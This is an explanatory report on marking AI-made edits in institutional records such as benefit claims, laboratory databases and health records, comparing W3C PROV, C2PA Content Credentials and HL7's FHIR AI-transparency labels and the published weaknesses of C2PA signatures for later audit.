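# Marking AI edits in institutional records for later audit

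## What a mark on a record has to do

An institutional record is information that an organisation keeps as evidence of what it knew, did or decided. Examples include hospital charts, police reports, benefit files, financial ledgers and the change history of a software project. Queen Mary University of London's *ISO 15489*, a summary of the international standard for records management, likewise treats information as a record because someone keeps it as evidence, to meet a legal duty or to do business.

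AI systems now write and alter institutional records. A mark is any sign that AI took part in producing or changing a record, whether the sign is attached to the record, hidden in it or kept beside it. It is part of the record's provenance, which is the history of what source material the record came from, who or what produced it, and when. The best-known marking methods (signed metadata, labels, watermarks) developed around images and video, and it is not obvious that they work for records made of fields, rows and versions.

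Marks on records were useful to archivists long before AI. The Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for institutions that keep digital material, lists four properties of a trustworthy record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. Integrity means that the record is complete and unaltered, and that any authorised addition is traceable and visible as an addition. An unmarked AI edit compromises integrity even when the edit is correct. It may also damage authenticity, because a note that a model drafted can appear under an employee's name.

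Auditors have already examined automated records at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays benefits to former service members and their families. Since 2020, VA software has read death certificates and survivors' application forms, applied fixed rules, and produced the decision, the payment award and the letter. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covered about 8,100 such decisions from a single year and estimated that at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter, often an incomplete summary of the evidence. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 2% of the decisions involved improper payments, which totaled at least $2.7 million.

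That software follows fixed rules, so a faulty rule produces the same fault every time, and a reviewer who finds it once knows where else to look. Generative AI gives a reviewer fewer such clues. In *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, told Congress that VA expects generative AI to be able to handle document intake, classification and preliminary adjudication of disability claims. Thomas warned that the opacity of such systems could keep VA itself from detecting errors. Hogan reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (2026) that VA employees already complain about an automated tool, built to speed up claims review, whose mistakes can delay or deny benefits.

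### How a structured record differs from a photograph

A structured record consists of named fields, rows or versions that software can read and change separately. One field may have been written ten years ago and the next ten seconds ago, by different authors, so a single statement about the origin of the whole record would be wrong about one of them. A single statement can cover everything in a photograph, because whoever edits it saves a new version of the whole file.

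Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, audited one such record, the database where a materials laboratory keeps its samples, files and measurements. Between March and October 2026 the database received 7,710 writes. Seven people made most of them. Language-model programs made 2,043, or 26%, some through an AI account that two of them shared and some through the first author's account. The programs wrote about ten times as fast as the people, with a median gap of one or two seconds between entries, so an auditor cannot assume that anyone watched each entry go in.

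The laboratory had replaced an earlier notebook, and 269 of the AI writes were a single batch that copied in results older than the database, with sample codes dating from December 2023 to April 2025. A plain count of AI writes includes that batch, although its measurements came from earlier laboratory work. Copying between organisations is now routine too. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US Social Security Administration can pull complete, structured medical records into a disability claim within seconds or minutes. If a hospital's AI system wrote one of the codes in such a record, the claims examiner will learn of it only if the mark was copied with the record.

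Organisations keep records for years, and an appeal or inquiry may reopen a file long after the vendor has retired the model that wrote part of it. A mark that only the original software can interpret is not much use by then.

### An invented benefit claim

An invented case illustrates the differences. A person applies to a public agency for a disability benefit, and the claim has five fields.

| Field | Value | How the value got there |
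|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 1,240 | An AI system reads a scanned payslip and fills the empty field |
| Disability code | M45 | The assessor types M54; the AI system compares it with the doctor's letter and corrects it to M45 |
| Date of claim | 2 March 2026 | A clerk types it from the form, without AI |
| Assessor's note | 120 words | A language model drafts the note; the assessor changes one sentence and saves it |
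| Decision | Granted | The AI system recommends a grant on screen; the assessor reads this and types "granted" |

The codes come from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's list of diagnoses. M54 is back pain and M45 is ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine, so swapping the two digits substantially changes the claim.

The amount of the AI system's output that remains varies across the fields it touched. The income figure is entirely its output, and so is the code, which replaced a person's entry. The note mixes AI output with a person's writing. The decision field contains only what the assessor typed, although the assessor might have typed something else without the recommendation. Partial influence means that AI shaped only some of a record's content, or shaped a person's judgement without leaving any text in the record.

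Advice of this sort is common. A former VA official told The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, that VA's Automated Decision Support speeds up claims but does not make the final decision on a veteran's rating. By the same account, making that decision is one of the quickest parts of a claim. Most of the software's contribution therefore comes before the rating decision, the entry that matters most to the claimant.

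### What an auditor needs to find out

An auditor who opens the benefit claim three years later will want to know, roughly in this order:

1. Was AI involved at all?
2. Where was it involved: in which fields, and in which versions of them?
3. Which system was it, in what version and with what settings?
4. What input did it work from?
5. Who approved the result?
6. Did it change the outcome?

A bare "AI-generated" label settles the first of these and perhaps the second. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical inquiry that needs much more information. A health system notices delays in following up abnormal test results, and in many of the affected visits the clinician had used an AI assistant to draft the note. The reviewers need to know which version of the assistant was running, which prompt templates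 and settings it had, how those changed over time, how often clinicians accepted drafts with almost no edits, and who authorised the wider rollout. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments these details are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and email threads.

For the benefit claim, the input is the payslip, the doctor's letter and anything else the system read. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for logging AI-assisted work, starts with the case of a reviewer who has one conclusion and wants to see the evidence for it, in order, with assurance that nobody has changed the record since.

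Human approval can involve different amounts of checking. At a House hearing in July 2026, a VA official said that a trained employee decides every disability claim, FedScoop reported. In the survivors' claims that the VA Office of Inspector General reviewed, which are for a separate benefit, the software could take a claim from start to letter with no person involved. An employee who clicks "accept" without opening the payslip falls between these two arrangements. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews of research literature, has reviewers record which fields AI filled in advance, which a person entered, and which someone checked against the source. Sample sizes and other figures that feed a calculation need that check before anyone uses them. The income figure in the benefit claim needs the same check, and a log entry reading "approved" would not establish that anyone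 had done it.

An AI edit's effect on the outcome is the hardest thing to find out, because it depends on what would have happened without the edit. Suppose the agency pays only people with incomes under 1,300, and the correct figure on the payslip is 1,420. The auditor can rerun the eligibility rule with that figure and see that the misreading changed the result. But if an assessor made the decision after seeing an AI recommendation, the auditor cannot rerun that decision without the recommendation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, treats this as a general limit on logs: a log can establish that a program produced a message, but a claim about what would have happened otherwise needs replay or some other form of inference.

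### Where a mark can sit

There are four places to put a mark.

- Metadata can travel with the file that holds the record, as Content Credentials do for images and video by means of a signed bundle of statements, the manifest. If a clerk exports the benefit claim as a PDF, a manifest can describe that PDF, but it stays behind when another program copies the five values into a database.
- A label on a single field can state that AI filled or changed that field, so the income figure can carry one while the date does not. It survives a transfer only if the receiving system has somewhere to store it.
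- A separate log can hold one entry for each change, with the time, the account and the program, and in an append-only log that is also hash-chained, like the one in *AuditWeave*, each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that a later change to an old entry breaks the match. The claim looks the same with or without the log, so the auditor must obtain both and match them by a shared identifier.
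- A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that software puts into the values themselves and that a detector can find later without any label. It needs many values with room for small changes, which a column of ten thousand incomes may offer and a single disability code does not.

### How marks fail

Stripping is the removal of a mark, either on purpose or as a side effect of copying, converting or cleaning data. Most of it probably involves no bad intent. For example, the labels are lost when an employee exports the benefit claim to a spreadsheet that has no column for them.

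Forging a mark means making a false one or altering a true one so that it becomes false. An assessor who mistyped the disability code might want the file to attribute the error to the software, while a vendor might want it attributed to the assessor. How easily either could forge a mark depends on how the mark was made. Wang and colleagues separate links that the running software records automatically, links that someone infers afterwards, and links that the AI agent declares about itself, which they rate the weakest. They also ask whether anything protects the trace against later changes. The descriptions of logging and provenance systems in their survey report no such protection, so an auditor has to trust whoever holds the log.

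Laundering through human edits happens when a person edits, retypes or approves AI content and the system then records it as theirs, so the AI mark is lost. The typed word "granted" in the benefit claim is a clear example. Penkov and Shen documented the same mechanism with instrument readings instead of AI output. They traced 26 numbers that people had typed into the database, and 13 matched what the laboratory's software extracts from the attached files. Because all 26 were typed, the database didn't link any of them to a file.

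Coverage is the share of actual AI edits that receive a mark. If the agency's system labels the income figure and the corrected code but not the drafted note or the advice, it has marked two AI actions out of four, and coverage on this claim is 50%. The figure matters most for what an auditor may conclude from an *unmarked* entry. Let p be the share of all edits that AI made and c the coverage, and assume no forged marks. Unmarked AI edits then make up p(1 − c) of all edits, and unmarked edits of every kind make up 1 − pc, so the chance that an unmarked edit came from AI is

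p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

If AI makes a quarter of the edits and 90% of AI edits are marked, an unmarked edit has about a 3% chance of being AI-made. If 50% are marked, the chance rises to about 14%, and the absence of a mark is weak evidence of human work.

An auditor cannot work out c from the marks alone, because missing marks can't be counted. The notebook that Penkov and Shen audited flags every write that arrives through its connection for language models, so coverage on that route should be close to complete. But an answer that a researcher copies from a chatbot and pastes into the ordinary desktop program would get no flag.

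### A common vocabulary: W3C PROV

Health software, code repositories and ledgers each have their own terms for who changed what. In April 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the standards body for the web, adopted a general vocabulary called the PROV data model. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines provenance in terms of three kinds of thing. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document or a value. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software. Because software can be an agent, PROV needed no new category for AI, and *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the existing agent class to AI agents in automated workflows.

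Four relations matter most. *Used* connects an activity to an entity it took in, and *wasGeneratedBy* connects a new entity to the activity that produced it. *WasDerivedFrom* connects an entity to an earlier one that it transforms, updates or builds on. *ActedOnBehalfOf* connects an agent to another agent that delegated the work and keeps some responsibility for the result. A fifth, *wasAssociatedWith*, connects an activity to the agent that had a role in it.

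In PROV's own notation, the correction of the disability code comes out like this:

```
entity(code-v1, [ ex:value="M54" ])
entity(code-v2, [ ex:value="M45" ])
entity(doctors-letter)
activity(correct-code)
agent(claims-ai, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(assessor,  [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])

used(correct-code, code-v1, -)
used(correct-code, doctors-letter, -)
wasGeneratedBy(code-v2, correct-code, 2026-03-09T10:14:03)
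wasDerivedFrom(code-v2, code-v1, [ prov:type='prov:Revision' ])
wasDerivedFrom(code-v2, doctors-letter)
wasAssociatedWith(correct-code, claims-ai)
actedOnBehalfOf(claims-ai, assessor, correct-code)
```

The old code and the new code are separate entities because the value is one of an entity's fixed aspects here. PROV therefore represents a changing database field as a series of unchanging entities. An organisation can write the first line only if it still has the old value. The laboratory notebook's log does not keep overwritten numbers, so an auditor could learn from it that a number had changed but not what it was before.

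The last line assigns responsibility to the assessor but does not record her approval, and she may never have looked at M45. If she did check it, the check is a second activity, which used code-v2 and is associated with her. An organisation that lets an AI system write through an employee's account cannot draw this distinction from account names, because the software and the person appear there as a single agent. PROV can also treat a set of these statements as an entity with its own provenance, so an auditor can ask who asserted them and when, which helps where forgery is a concern.

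*WasDerivedFrom* needs the most care. Moreau and Missier point out that an activity may use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first. For example, a painter can mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, if the AI system had the payslip open while it corrected the code, it used the payslip, but the corrected code does not derive from it. The same doubt is harder to settle for the decision field. The assessor's activity used the recommendation and generated the word "granted", and a log can show both. But PROV has no test for when derivation holds, so anyone who records that the decision derived from the recommendation needs evidence beyond the log that the recommendation influenced it.

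## Content Credentials for media files and for files that hold records

Content Credentials are the main industry scheme for signed provenance metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, writes the specification. According to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates support it. The scheme is built around files, and organisations keep many records as files. Exporting a letter or spreadsheet from a database also produces a file.

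### How a program makes and checks a manifest

In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) gives the job of making a manifest to a program called the claim generator, which might run in a camera or a document editor. It works roughly like this:

1. The program writes a set of assertions, which are separate statements about the file, such as when someone created it and what edits followed.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file's bytes, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of those bytes change, and stores the hash as one of the assertions. C2PA calls this a hard binding.
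3. It lists the assertions in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. It may also ask an outside time-stamping authority to certify when the signature existed.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into the manifest, and stores the manifest inside the file or separately.

The signer is whoever holds the key, often a software company or a device maker and not the person at the keyboard.

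A program called a validator checks the manifest. It tests the signature and looks for the signer's certificate authority on a list of trusted ones. It then recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the stored hash. If somebody has changed a digit in a signed PDF, the two hashes differ and the check fails.

When a second program edits the file, it makes a new manifest that refers to the old version as an ingredient. It labels each ingredient with its relationship to the new file: *parentOf* for an earlier version of the same file, *componentOf* for material placed in it, and *inputTo* for something a model took as input while producing it. The *inputTo* relationship is close to PROV's *used*, and C2PA likewise separates it from derivation, because a prompt is context for the output and not part of it.

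A validator can compare only the newest manifest's hash with the current file, because the earlier hashes were computed from earlier versions. To confirm what the second version of a report contained, an auditor needs a stored copy of that version. The chain of manifests may also be incomplete, since C2PA lets a program remove a branch of the history and leave a summary label in its place.

### How the 2026 guidance marks AI work

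C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*, published on 30 July 2026, is non-binding guidance for developers. Its main signal is the *digitalSourceType* field, attached to each action in the file's history. The field's values come from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media.

| Value | Meaning |
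|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A trained model created the whole file, without existing media as its main input |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced the file |
| compositeSynthetic | The file mixes several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| humanEdits | A person produced the content or the change |

Suppose the benefits agency from the invented claim also keeps a PDF report on each case, and the assessor's note fills paragraphs 3 to 5 of its first section. The language model drafts those paragraphs and the assessor then changes a sentence. In shortened form, the manifest's list of actions would look like this:

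```
{ "action": "c2pa.opened",
  "parameters": { "ingredients": [ <earlier version of the report> ] } },

{ "action": "c2pa.edited",
  "when": "2026-03-09T10:20:00Z",
  "softwareAgent": { "name": "Claims AI", "version": "2.1" },
  "digitalSourceType": ".../compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia",
  "changes": [ <from path=/Document/Sect[1]/P[3]
                to   path=/Document/Sect[1]/P[5]> ] },

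{ "action": "c2pa.edited",
  "when": "2026-03-09T10:31:00Z",
  "softwareAgent": { "name": "Claims Desktop", "version": "7.0" },
  "digitalSourceType": ".../humanEdits" }
```

The *changes* entry is a region of interest, which can be an area of an image, a stretch of time in a recording, a range of pages or a passage of text. The paths in the example work because a tagged PDF contains a tree of its sections and paragraphs. In an untagged PDF, the region is a page number and a rectangle on that page. C2PA recommends recording regions but makes them optional because some editing tools can't determine exactly where they made changes. If a later editor inserts a paragraph near the top, "P[3]" still refers to the old numbering, which is another reason to keep the old file.

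The vocabulary can be confusing. In one of C2PA's examples, an AI tool enhances an existing file, but the action has the value for wholly generated media. In another, an AI edit has the composite value. An auditor who counted AI-made files by this field without checking the action it belongs to would get the totals wrong.

A second assertion, *c2pa.ai-disclosure*, holds details of the model. It must include the model's type, and can also include the model's name, its identifier and a "human oversight level", for which C2PA gives the example "prompt_guided". That value describes how far people took part in generating the content. It does not name the assessor who approved the note or establish that she read the draft before saving it. An agency that wanted her approval in the manifest would have to add its own field.

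The *inputTo* ingredients can hold the prompt, the random seed and other settings, and each document the model read. If all of this is filled in, an auditor could learn whether AI was involved in the report, which paragraphs it wrote, which model wrote them and what material it used. They would learn little about approval and nothing about whether the draft changed the outcome.

Filling in everything in a manifest is risky when the inputs are medical. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data, and a doctor's letter embedded in the manifest would go to everyone who receives the PDF. The specification allows a later program to redact assertions if the new claim declares the redaction. But World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* cautions that implementations could override some of C2PA's privacy guidance and mechanisms.

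### Text files, tables and sidecars

Much of what organisations exchange is text with no obvious place for a manifest. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study from January 2026, Young, Vaughan and colleagues wrote that C2PA metadata suited only a few kinds of text, in formats that support metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification, from April 2026, provides for text more widely. Encypher, a company that helped write the text rules, has a software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, that supports three methods.

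A web page can hold the manifest, or a link to it, in its header. Structured text, such as source code and configuration files, can hold it in a comment, which programs ignore when they run or load the file. In a file of database commands written in SQL, where two hyphens begin a comment, the block takes one line:

```
-- -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- <link or encoded manifest> -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
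```

The third method is for plain text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between two forms of the character before them. Since a byte also has 256 possible values, a program can represent each byte of a manifest as one selector and append the selectors to the text. They can survive copying and pasting. Most selectors take four bytes in the usual encoding, so a 10-kilobyte manifest adds almost 40 kilobytes to a 120-word note.

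In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) raised C2PA's method with the committee that maintains Unicode, when the method was already part of version 2.3 of the C2PA specification. They object that it uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. The committee had earlier discouraged invisible control characters for AI declarations because they can disrupt searching and text display. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's placement of the characters makes such disruption unlikely. They suspect that the EU's marking rules for AI-generated text created the urgency.

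None of the three methods suits CSV or JSON, the two formats that databases commonly export. Another software library, writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text*, lists supported comment styles for SQL, YAML, XML and many programming languages, but none for CSV or JSON. Standard JSON has no comments, and CSV has no agreed way to write one. Encypher's library permits the invisible characters in any text file, but a strict JSON reader rejects anything except white space after the closing bracket, and a program importing a CSV file would probably treat the characters as part of the last cell.

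The agency's remaining choice is to keep the manifest in a separate file, called a sidecar, next to the export or in the cloud. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends external storage for formats that do not support embedding. An employee who emails the CSV file may well forget the sidecar. C2PA also provides for manifest repositories, which avoid that problem because a recipient can search them using the content itself. The search can fail if someone has opened the CSV file in a spreadsheet program and saved it again, since the program may rewrite dates or line endings and so change the hash.

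### One hash and a changing database

C2PA defines an asset as a file or stream of data, and a note extends "file" to cloud-native and dynamically generated data. So the definition does not exclude a database. The difficulty comes from the hash, which covers one fixed sequence of bytes. These two lines hold the same facts about the benefit claim:

```
{"code": "M45", "income": 1240}
{"income": 1240, "code": "M45"}
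```

A claims system would treat a PDF, a CSV file and a screen display of one claim as the same record, but their hashes are unrelated.

Database records also change often. If a clerk corrects the date of claim, the old hash stops matching, and a validator cannot distinguish that correction from tampering. People also rarely request every field in a record. An examiner who requests only the income and the code can't check them against a hash of all five fields without the other three.

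The C2PA specification lets a viewer verify one fragment of a video without the rest. A program hashes each fragment separately and combines the hashes in a tree. The same method could work for a table, with one branch for each row, but C2PA's rules for these trees apply only to the MP4 family of video formats. C2PA also has a hash for collections of files, such as the folders of a training dataset. That would suit a nightly export of the whole database, although if a value changed twice in a day, the export would miss the first change.

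The agency could sign every version of every row if it fixed a single way of writing a row as bytes and had each new manifest name the previous version as its parent. The manifests would need little storage. Goedecke's *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, a software engineer's essay from mid-2026, puts the size of a manifest at tens or hundreds of kilobytes. At 10 kilobytes each, the 7,710 writes to the laboratory notebook that Penkov and Shen audited would need about 77 megabytes. But the result would in effect be a signed change log in a format designed for photographs, and because the manifests would sit in a repository beside the database, someone looking at a row would see no mark.

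Content Credentials are better suited to records that no longer change, such as a decision letter, a signed report or a file prepared for a court. Young and colleagues recommend that organisations explore provenance for authentic documents and transcripts, including a history of the changes made to them.

### What a valid signature proves

In a study by Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, Young and colleagues considered files that have a manifest, a watermark and a stored fingerprint of the content, all created in a secure online service. They counted 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence, and these fall into two situations. In one, the manifest is present and its hash matches the file. In the other, somebody has removed the manifest, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it whose hash matches.

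Even then, the checker knows only that neither the file nor the signer's statements have changed since signing. Whether the statements are true depends on the signer. Microsoft can vouch for them when its own service both generated and signed the file. If a desktop program signs the assessor's report, the auditor has to trust that program and the computer it ran on. Young and colleagues do not expect high confidence from conventional offline devices, because a determined user can reach the signing key. An agency would therefore do better to sign reports on a central server that its assessors and their managers cannot control.

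An accurate credential can also mislead. In what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, someone takes a genuine photograph, makes a trivial change with an AI tool, and lets the tool sign the result as AI-modified. A viewer who sees only a short label may dismiss the whole picture as fake. Someone could discredit a genuine payslip in the same way. Regions of interest offer some defence, because an examiner can see that the AI tool altered only a blank margin and not the income figure.

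### The Maryland security analysis

The harshest assessment of C2PA comes from Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with co-authors at the US National Security Agency and the forensics firm Hacker Factor. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, they examined the specification and several validators, and used formal methods (mathematical models of the protocol) to look for attacks. They concluded in April that C2PA does not meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

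The trusted timestamp is one weak point. The signature protects the file and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to an image, and validators displayed the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so the replacement presumably makes a file look newer than it is. That could still matter in the benefit claim if a note the assessor signed before the decision appeared to date from after it.

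When someone steals or misuses a signing key, the issuer can revoke the key's certificate. C2PA makes it optional for validators to check for revocation, partly to protect privacy, since the permitted check queries an online service. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid. A second validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

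Golaszewski and colleagues also found that C2PA-approved validators sometimes contradicted each other about the same image, including on whether AI had made it. They attribute this to permissive rules and to missing information, such as which version of the specification was in use. A claimant's lawyer and an agency's auditor could therefore check the same file with different approved validators and get opposite answers.

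The last of these problems is that the hash skips some bytes. It has to skip an embedded manifest, because a hash cannot cover the manifest that contains it. C2PA also lets programs exclude other data so that a user can later remove it for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put a photograph's location in an excluded range. The team replaced the location with a false one, and a validator displayed it without a warning. In a report on a benefit claim, the equivalent would be a case number or date in the PDF's metadata. An auditor therefore needs to know which bytes the signature covers before relying on any of them.

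The UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a notice for a February talk on the work, conceded that C2PA makes changes to its assertions evident. The April summary withdrew that concession because an attacker with a compromised key can sign anything and pass validation. The cryptography itself was not broken, and the two judgements are compatible if the first assumes a safe key and the second a stolen one.

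The team says that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of its suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of its concerns. Version 2.3 lets a program state which version of the specification it followed but does not require it to. Young and colleagues say C2PA's certification programme now assigns security levels to signing certificates, which could help validators distinguish a well-protected server from a hackable phone. But Golaszewski and colleagues say the programme certifies products without a technical review.

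Goedecke is more optimistic about forgery. He downloaded a forged image that Krawetz had made to illustrate a worst case. The checker now flagged its signer as untrusted, because C2PA had since launched an official trust list, which held only 26 certificates when Goedecke wrote.

An agency that signs and checks its own files can avoid several of the weaknesses. It can require revocation checks, choose one validator and exclude only the manifest from the hash. But it does not control the tools that a court or a claimant uses.

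### Credentials that expire before the record does

In January 2025, an image from a pilot programme run by the Arizona Secretary of State passed validation. A year later it failed in two widely used validators, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and report that some signed media have become unverifiable within months.

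The paper compares this with how long US law requires organisations to keep certain records: 22 months for election records, two years for political advertisements and 25 months for some financial records. A credential that lapses after a year covers only about half of each period. For the invented auditor who opens the benefit claim three years later, it would cover only about a third of the time.

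In C2PA's specification, by contrast, a photograph's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". The reasoning is that a trusted timestamp shows the signature existed while the certificate was still valid, so later expiry shouldn't matter. But the timestamp is optional, and without one a validator can't reliably tell an old signature from one made after the certificate expired. An attacker can also remove a timestamp, so the flaw the Maryland team found affects the part that long-term checking depends on.

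Trust lists change too. C2PA froze its interim list on 1 January 2026 and moved to the official one. In its transition plan, C2PA promised that content signed while a certificate was valid would always count as valid "against the legacy trust model". That promise helps an archive only if validators in 2029 still apply the old model.

As a partial remedy, a later program can add a manifest to prove that the file and its signature existed at a given time. C2PA's implementation guidance suggests this for files signed without a timestamp. A records office could do it routinely when a file arrives, well before the certificate expires, and store the result of a full validation alongside the file. Somebody would then have to maintain the credentials for as long as the organisation keeps the record. Archivists are familiar with this work, but most agencies that might buy a tool with Content Credentials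 built in are not.

### Adoption and stripping

Few files on the open web have a manifest. IPTC checks images from news sites around the world, and its *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of the 6,845 images analysed by 1 July 2026 (0.22%) had one, up from 0.09% in the first crawl in May. Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid. One image had changed after signing, which typically happens when the network that delivers a site's images compresses them again. Another had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website, and OpenAI had signed six.

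Goedecke cites a similar figure from FotoForensics, an image-analysis service that Krawetz runs. It receives about a dozen signed images a week, or roughly 600 of the 900,000 images it processes in a year, and AI tools made nearly all of the signed ones. Neither count distinguishes images that were never signed from those that lost their manifests before they were counted.

Manifests are often stripped from files. Goedecke writes that a signed image sent as a Facebook message and downloaded again comes back without its manifest. Platforms re-encode uploads to save space, and keeping the manifests would add to their storage costs. A watermark can help a checker find a stored copy of the manifest, but the watermark and the manifest may contradict each other. So few files carry manifests that an auditor can infer almost nothing from a missing one.

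Content Credentials are better suited to an organisation's own records. An agency can make its export program sign every letter and report, and can configure its document system to leave the signed files unaltered. Coverage of those exports could then be close to complete, and would not depend on how Facebook handles files. Copying and pasting would remain a gap, as it is in the laboratory notebook. In Goedecke's example, ChatGPT generates a spreadsheet and marks it as AI-made, but if a user pastes its contents into a new workbook and saves that, the new file counts as human work. Coverage also would not extend to documents that claimants send in, such as a scanned payslip, which will probably arrive with no manifest.

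## Health records: labels on AI-produced fields

Content Credentials describe whole files, but health systems also exchange records in much smaller pieces. The usual standard for this is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), published by Health Level Seven International (HL7), a standards body for health data. FHIR divides a record into resources of fixed types, such as an Observation, which holds one measurement or finding, and a DiagnosticReport, which holds a test report. Each resource has named fields, called elements. A program can request or change one resource separately from the rest of the patient's chart.

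HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to marking AI involvement in these resources. It defines AI broadly, as any computer logic that handles health data in a way that might affect confidence in the data later. Software that summarises notes or interprets scans clearly qualifies. Older rule-based software might qualify too, and if two vendors disagree about which software counts, their marks will mean slightly different things.

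HL7's ballot on the guide had closed by the end of January 2026, according to the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026), which contributed to the guide. The working copy is now labelled version 1.0.0, for trial use, but HL7 still describes it as a continuous build and not an authorised publication, so details may change.

Testing has been small-scale. HL7 holds "connectathons", where developers test their systems together. At the September 2025 event, one system sent FHIR data with AI tags and another picked out the tagged resources, according to the *Connectathon 40 Track Report* (2025). The report counted at least nine attendees. CHAI reported that in January 2026, participants reviewed the draft and produced one complete example.

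The guide has also had some live use. *Agents on FHIR* (2026), the health software company Health Samurai's summary of an August meeting with some of the guide's authors, describes a German system running in two outpatient practices with about ten doctors. Its engineer, Malte Sussdorff, said that connecting the guide to the product took about an hour with an AI agent, followed by a day of implementation, so the work is evidently quick for a team that wants to do it. These trials provide little evidence of what happens when marked data reaches a system whose developers have never heard of the guide.

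### The AIAST label

The basic label is a code, AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It goes in *meta.security*, a block at the top of every type of resource, so a program can check a resource for AI involvement without first identifying its type or making a second request. HL7 requires the label on any resource that AI influenced in any way, even if AI wrote only one field. The sender can optionally label the individual fields too.

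HL7's example of a partly AI-made record is a laboratory report on a blood culture. AI wrote the conclusion and the diagnosis code, and had no part in the rest. In shortened form, the report looks like this:

```
{ "resourceType": "DiagnosticReport",
  "meta": { "security": [ { "code": "PROCESSINLINELABEL" },
                          { "code": "AIAST" } ] },
  "issued": "2013-03-11T10:28:00+01:00",
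  "result": [ <link to Observation f206> ],
  "conclusion": "Blood culture tested positive on staphylococcus aureus",
  "_conclusion": { "extension": [ <field label: AIAST> ] },
  "conclusionCode": [ {
      "extension": [ <field label: AIAST> ],
      "coding": [ { "system": <SNOMED CT>,
                    "code": "428763004",
                    "display": "Staphylococcus aureus bacteraemia" } ] } ] }
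```

The diagnosis code comes from SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms, and means that the patient has *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria in the blood. PROCESSINLINELABEL indicates that some fields further down have their own labels. The conclusion is plain text and can't contain a label, so its label is in a companion field whose name starts with an underscore. The diagnosis code is a larger structure that can contain its own label.

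An auditor can see from this report that AI supplied the interpretation, and can follow the link to Observation f206 to compare that interpretation with the laboratory's finding. The corrected disability code in the hypothetical benefit claim could have the same kind of label, but the label would not preserve the old value.

In the HL7 ballot version of the example, the top of the report had only the PROCESSINLINELABEL code, so a program that looked there for AIAST would have missed the AI-written diagnosis. The newer version, HL7's *DiagnosticReport f202*, has both codes at the top.

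That change makes AI involvement easier to find, but it also makes it easier to discard too much. HL7 expects some recipients to filter records by the label. A team training a new model may want to exclude AI-influenced data, while a study of a whole population may be able to tolerate it. A filter that checks only the top of the blood culture report would discard the laboratory's findings along with the AI system's conclusion. A more careful filter could remove the conclusion and keep the rest.

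The careful filter works only if the sender labelled the fields. If a report has AIAST at the top and no field labels, its AI content could range from one suggested code to the whole document. Even in the blood culture report, a reader who treats the unlabelled fields as free of AI is trusting the sender to have labelled every field AI contributed to.

### The Provenance resource

AIAST does not identify the AI system. That information goes in a separate resource called Provenance, which FHIR adapted from the W3C PROV vocabulary. A Provenance for the blood culture report might look like this:

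```
{ "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [ <the report, field conclusionCode> ],
  "occurredDateTime": <when the AI system ran>,
  "reason": [ AIAST ],
  "agent": [ { "type": author,   "who": <the AI system> },
             { "type": verifier, "who": <the clinician> } ],
  "entity": [ { "role": "derivation", "what": <the prompt> },
              { "role": "derivation", "what": <the model card> },
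              { "role": "source",     "what": <Observation f206> } ] }
```

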